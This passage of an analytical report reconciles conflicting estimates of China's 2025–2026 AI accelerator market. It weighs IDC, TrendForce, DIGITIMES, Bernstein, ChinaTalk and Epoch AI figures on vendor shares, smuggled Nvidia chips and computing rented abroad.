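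A table of 2025 shipments in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* credits TrendForce, but its figures are almost identical to IDC's. It gives Nvidia 55%, while TrendForce's own figure for all foreign suppliers is 34%. The credit is therefore probably wrong, and the table isn't independent support for IDC.

DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators and estimates about 900,000 Chinese units for 2025, against IDC's 1.65 million. Leaving out the smaller vendors' cheaper cards doesn't fully explain the gap. IDC counted 812,000 units from Huawei, which would leave only 88,000 of DIGITIMES's total for all other vendors, and T-Head alone shipped three times that number. DIGITIMES must therefore have excluded some of Huawei's chips as well, or estimated fewer of them.

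Huawei's output was in dispute before IDC published its figures. In an analysis of American export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed a deliberately high 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which it called double the highest public estimates. IDC later counted slightly more. Part of the difference may be that shipments exceeded production, because Huawei was still using up older stock in 2025. ChinaTalk's total of 1.25 million Huawei chips since early 2024, which draws on Epoch AI's data, is closer to IDC's figure.

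Growth rates avoid some of these differences in definition. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce expects Chinese vendors' high-end shipments to rise by more than 83% in 2026. If their shipments of all the accelerators IDC counts grew that fast, they would reach about 3.0 million, or 63% of the market IDC forecasts. DIGITIMES expects growth of 136%, which would bring the total to 3.9 million, or 82%. The 63% share is close to the 64% for the first half, while 82% would require a much stronger second half.

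Bernstein's forecast differs from IDC's data mainly on Nvidia's share. Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would reach about 50%, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported that Bernstein also forecast about 12% for AMD and placed Cambricon among the leading vendors after Huawei. IDC's count ranks T-Head above Cambricon, so Bernstein's order is closer to the ranking by revenue.

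Nvidia has 8% in one estimate and 34% in the other, and measuring in dollars doesn't explain the gap. Nvidia's chips usually cost more than Chinese ones, so its share should be higher in dollars than in units. Bernstein's forecast, made before the year began, may have been wrong or may have left out chips that reached China unofficially.

Bernstein's published figures are also hard to reconcile. TMTPost gave Nvidia's share in 2025 as 54%, but six months later the Associated Press gave about 40%, probably because Bernstein had revised its estimate. Diakov reported that Bernstein expected Huawei to earn about $12 billion from accelerators in 2026. If that is half of the market, the whole market is worth $24 billion, well below the $37 billion Diakov gave for 2025. One total may describe what vendors can supply and the other what buyers want.

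Which chips are counted can matter even more than whether they are measured in units or money. 中金在线 published a projection that Chinese companies would have only 6.5% of the country's market for general-purpose GPUs in 2025. That category presumably leaves out Huawei and the other makers of non-GPU accelerators, which accounted for most Chinese shipments.

### Are smuggled chips in the count?

IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia units is too high to consist only of official sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that the company's share in China was zero, and Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's revenue forecast for May to July also excluded sales of data-center computing chips to China, according to the Associated Press. Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) of Huawei therefore had good reason to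 call Nvidia's share hard to measure.

Smuggling probably explains only a small part of Nvidia's 678,000 units. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in chips with the combined computing power of 312,000 H100s in 2025, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. At that pace, half a year would bring in 156,000 chips (23% of Nvidia's units) if all were as powerful as an H100, or 62,000 (9%) if all were B200s. The top of ChinaTalk's range would account for at most 42%.

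The rest may include H20s that distributors or server makers already had in stock, or weaker Nvidia cards that ChinaTalk doesn't list. The 2025 figures leave a similar gap. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.5 million H20s were sold legally before sales stopped in April 2025. Even if all of those are counted toward 2025, adding 312,000 smuggled chips gives 1.8 million, almost 400,000 fewer than the 2.2 million Nvidia units IDC counted that year. If many of the additional units were weak cards, Nvidia's share of computing power would be even lower than in the illustration above.

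There is a similar gap for AMD, whose chips are part of the 38%. According to Epoch AI data reported by ChinaTalk, Chinese buyers have purchased 32,500 of AMD's MI308X chips to date, while IDC counted 160,000 AMD units in 2025. If AMD's sales are as low as Epoch AI's figure suggests, either nearly all of the unnamed remainder comes from Chinese vendors or IDC's total for it is too high.

If IDC missed smuggled chips entirely, counting them would add 62,000 to 156,000 units to the first-half market and reduce the 38% to between 35% and 37%. The effect on shares of computing power would be much larger because smugglers prefer the best chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power,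 and more than three times what ChinaTalk attributes to all Chinese vendors except Huawei.

Estimates of smuggling can change quickly. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Trade records also suggest a large hidden flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A market count that relies on reports from server makers could easily miss machines that resellers divert after the first sale.

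### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also use accelerators in foreign data centers, either in clusters built for them or through cloud providers. ChinaTalk's examples include a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. IDC counts accelerators shipped to data centers in China, so its total excludes these chips even when a Chinese company is the only user.

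ChinaTalk estimates this rented computing at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million, because its upper bound is the capacity that Chinese companies could be renting, and cloud providers don't publish how much those companies actually rent.

The table lists ChinaTalk's middle estimates. They cover chips accumulated over several years, so they are not directly comparable with IDC's six-month shipment figures.

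| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Part of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 25% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Other Chinese vendors | 204,000 | 7% |

Chinese chips provide about half of the computing power inside China but less than a third of what Chinese companies can use in total. Chinese vendors other than Huawei provide 11% and 7%, respectively. Their share of new supply is probably higher, because their shipments grew quickly in late 2025 and 2026, and ChinaTalk's totals for several of them end before that growth.
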